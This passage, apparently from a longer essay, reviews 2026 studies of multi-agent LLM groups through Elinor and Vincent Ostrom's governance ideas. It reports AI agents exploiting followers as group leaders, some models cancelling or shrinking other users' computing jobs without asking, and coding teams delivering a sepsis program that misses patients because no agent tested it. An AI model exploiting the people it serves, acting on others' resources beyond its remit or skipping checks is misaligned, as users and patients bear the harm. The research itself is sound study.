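Most of these simulations have one pool and one group, so they test self-government more than polycentric government. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) tests polycentric government directly and cites both Ostroms.

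In the model, an agent can act alone at a cost of 1 unit per round or join a group whose members split that cost. Joining means handing decisions to the group's leader, called the centre, which costs each follower 0.6 units. A group of two saves each member only 0.5 units, so it isn't worth joining. A group of three saves each member two thirds of a unit, so three is the smallest group worth joining.

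The centre can also exploit a follower, taking 0.4 units from it in each of the five rounds before anyone may leave. The follower then quits, and the centre and every other remaining member must each cover slightly more of the group's costs. The increase is 0.17 units a round if the group had three members, and less than 0.01 if it had 14.

A centre gains about 1.96 units by exploiting one follower for five rounds, with later rounds counted slightly less than earlier ones. If the follower leaves and nobody replaces it, the centre loses about 2.26 units in a group of seven but only 1.70 in a group of eight. The threat of leaving can therefore deter exploitation in groups of up to seven members. Dividing all 30 agents into groups of three to seven requires at least five groups.

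A single large government may exploit people because no one person's departure matters to it. This argument for having several centres doesn't depend on local knowledge or experimentation.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations with 30 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. At least two groups of the right size existed in 117 of the 200 periods, but the groups were not stable. Some grew to 14 members, exploited them, shrank and grew again. Five simulations began with everybody under one centre, and five began with everybody independent. After the first period, followers were exploited in 53 percent of the rounds they spent in groups when they had begun under one centre, compared with 42 percent when they had begun independent. In the simulations that began with one centre, the centres ended up with 104 percent of the total gains from cooperation, so the followers as a whole would have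 been better off alone. In the other five, followers kept 8 percent of the gains.

The calculation failed because it assumed that nobody would replace a departing member. In the simulation, former members could return and new ones could join, so a centre lost little by driving people away. GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, seems to have accounted for this better than Luna. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave Sol the same 1,988 decisions that Luna had faced as a centre. Sol chose to exploit somebody new in 42 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for Luna, and its explanations more often mentioned that new members would arrive.

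The followers had almost no protection except the ability to leave a centre. They couldn't see whether it had exploited other members, complain to a court or vote it out. Vincent Ostrom had also insisted on shared rules and on officials who obey the law, so these simulations are a fair picture of many centres without those other conditions. A public record of which centres had exploited their followers would be the natural addition.

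### One agent each, or one for everyone

People who share a budget or a calendar may soon each use their own AI agent to manage it. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared this arrangement with a single coordinator agent that receives everyone's requests and serves them all. They tested up to five recent models on 77 scenarios in four settings. When users had separate agents, each agent received its own user's wishes and could message the others.

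The results below are for Claude Opus 5. The first three rows show the score as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| What the users share | Separate agents | One coordinator | Separate agents with added rules |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A budget for AI computing | 30% | 64% | Beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, with a leader told to put valuable jobs first |
| A queue for releasing software | 81% | 92% | 97%, with a leader and a known order of priority |
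| A clinic's full calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3%, with stricter booking instructions |
| A group meal, restaurant or trip booking | About half the coordinator's success rate | – | 73% of failed attempts succeeded on a second try, if agents had to read their messages before paying, compared with 46% otherwise |

The separate agents failed for different reasons in different settings. In the computing setting, many did nothing, especially in larger groups. With four users, 66 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's agents took some action, but with 16 users only 10 percent did. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents tended to book an urgent patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. In the group bookings, an agent had usually been sent the crucial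 request but often paid before reading it.

Messaging didn't always help. In the clinic, where the agents could also read shared notes about patients, Opus 5's agents succeeded in 81 percent of cases without messaging and 69.5 percent with it. Perhaps they could already get the information they needed from the notes, much as Ostrom's irrigators could see the water level every morning.

The coordinator, which stands for the single optimizing intelligence, beat the unaided team in every setting in the table. With suitable rules, however, separate agents did better than the coordinator in the clinic, the software queue and all but the largest computing groups, as the last column shows. In the group bookings, a leader who controlled payment made no difference, but a rule about reading messages helped a great deal. This fits Ostrom's finding that no particular rule worked everywhere and that successful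 rules suited the place.

Two features of the design also favour the coordinator. All the users tell it truthfully what they want, whereas real people competing for a budget have a reason to exaggerate. And in the computing and software settings, Paliskara and colleagues assign each job a value in advance, so the coordinator has a right answer to find. Plural technologists are mostly concerned with cases where people disagree about what is valuable. In such cases, a coordinator could divide a research budget perfectly by one group's standards and still anger everyone else.

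The comparison is also not completely fair to the coordinator, which did not receive the extra instructions that helped the teams and might have improved with them. The safest conclusion is that giving each person an agent and a chat channel is a poor way to share something scarce, and that shared rules matter at least as much as the number of agents.

### Eight coders and nobody responsible

Agents can also fail together when they all work for the same employer. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent split it among eight coding agents that could not message one another.

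The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and sending everybody else home at $500 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, even with no false alarms.

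Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught far fewer cases than the same model did alone, a gap of 59 percentage points, or roughly 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and small for two less capable models. Better models did not always make worse teams. In recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17.

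Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' work to see what had gone wrong. In the sepsis teams, each coder tended to finish its own part. Agents were less likely to run the whole program on real data, to notice that it would let patients die, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and first studied it in bystanders to emergencies. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but only four points higher once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fit the news task less well.

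Several obvious remedies did not reliably help:

- a group chat
- having agents review one another's code, even with instructions to look for safety problems
- telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety

The best results came when the manager both wrote down what a safe system had to achieve and put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's code. The safety lead alone often helped, because somebody now tested the whole program. The document alone produced smaller and less consistent improvements, apparently by making the coders more cautious. A version of the two measures together also improved the ethics of business proposals that agents wrote for clients, some of whom wanted help with things like evading sanctions.

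The team had one owner, one goal and one manager, so it was closer to a small bureaucracy than to a group of independent bodies, and this problem should not count against plural institutions in particular. A company that built a single optimizing intelligence out of thousands of cooperating agents would face the same problem on a larger scale. All the agents were also Claude models, and other companies' models may divide responsibility differently.

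The six hospitals should still take the warning seriously. Each would check whether the alarms worked on its own wards but might assume that somebody else was checking whether the model missed patients across the region. A monthly meeting would be the equivalent of the group chat. It would be better to name a person who is responsible for missed cases and can have the model changed, whichever hospital's records caused the fault.

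### What the simulated groups lacked

The successful groups Ostrom studied had monitors, penalties that members accepted, ways to change the rules and, usually, a government that recognized them. Hardly any of the simulated groups had all of these. GovSim's agents could see one another's catches and make promises, but could not enforce them. The followers in *The Delegation Dilemma* could leave but had few other options. The agents in *Worse Together* mostly shared a resource with no agreed way to divide it. Ostrom would therefore have predicted these groups' failures, which are evidence against the simpler idea that cooperation will follow once every person or group has its own AI.

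These studies don't show that Ostrom's institutions would have saved these groups. The additions that helped most were usually rules or leaders that the experimenters chose, whereas Ostrom's villagers had worked out their own over generations. Paliskara and colleagues point out that there may be nobody to appoint a leader when agents from different companies meet on the internet. In one study, agents did write their own laws, but it involved only five agents and one lake.

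The simulated groups also lacked variety, because nearly all consisted of copies of one model. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how this can reduce the amount of work a group finishes. Nine agents each sent a request to facility A or facility B, or waited. To finish all eight jobs, a group needed at least six requests at A and at least two at B. When OpenAI's Sol model received the same number in all nine prompts, 17 of the 24 groups sent every request to A and finished only six jobs. The other seven groups sent almost nothing to A and finished even fewer. The researchers then shuffled the numbers so that each agent in a group saw a different one. The overall share of requests sent to A barely changed, but nine of the 24 groups now finished all eight jobs.

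This is good evidence for the plural technologists' claim that differences within a group are useful, and it took very little to create them. But the evidence comes from a task in which everybody gains when the agents spread out. Differences can also make agreement harder, as they did in some of the later experiments with people.

No result so far settles what happens when separate groups, each with its own rules, draw on the same resource. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) includes a game that could help answer this. Ten agents in two groups share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to ten. Whatever they leave in the pool triples, and all ten share it equally. If nobody takes anything, each ends up with 30 units, and if everybody takes the maximum, each ends up with ten. An agent that takes one more unit gains a net 0.7,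 while the other nine lose a total of 2.7. Each group can punish its own members but not members of the other group. Two groups could therefore each enforce their own rules perfectly and still drain the pool, unless they shared an authority or agreement.
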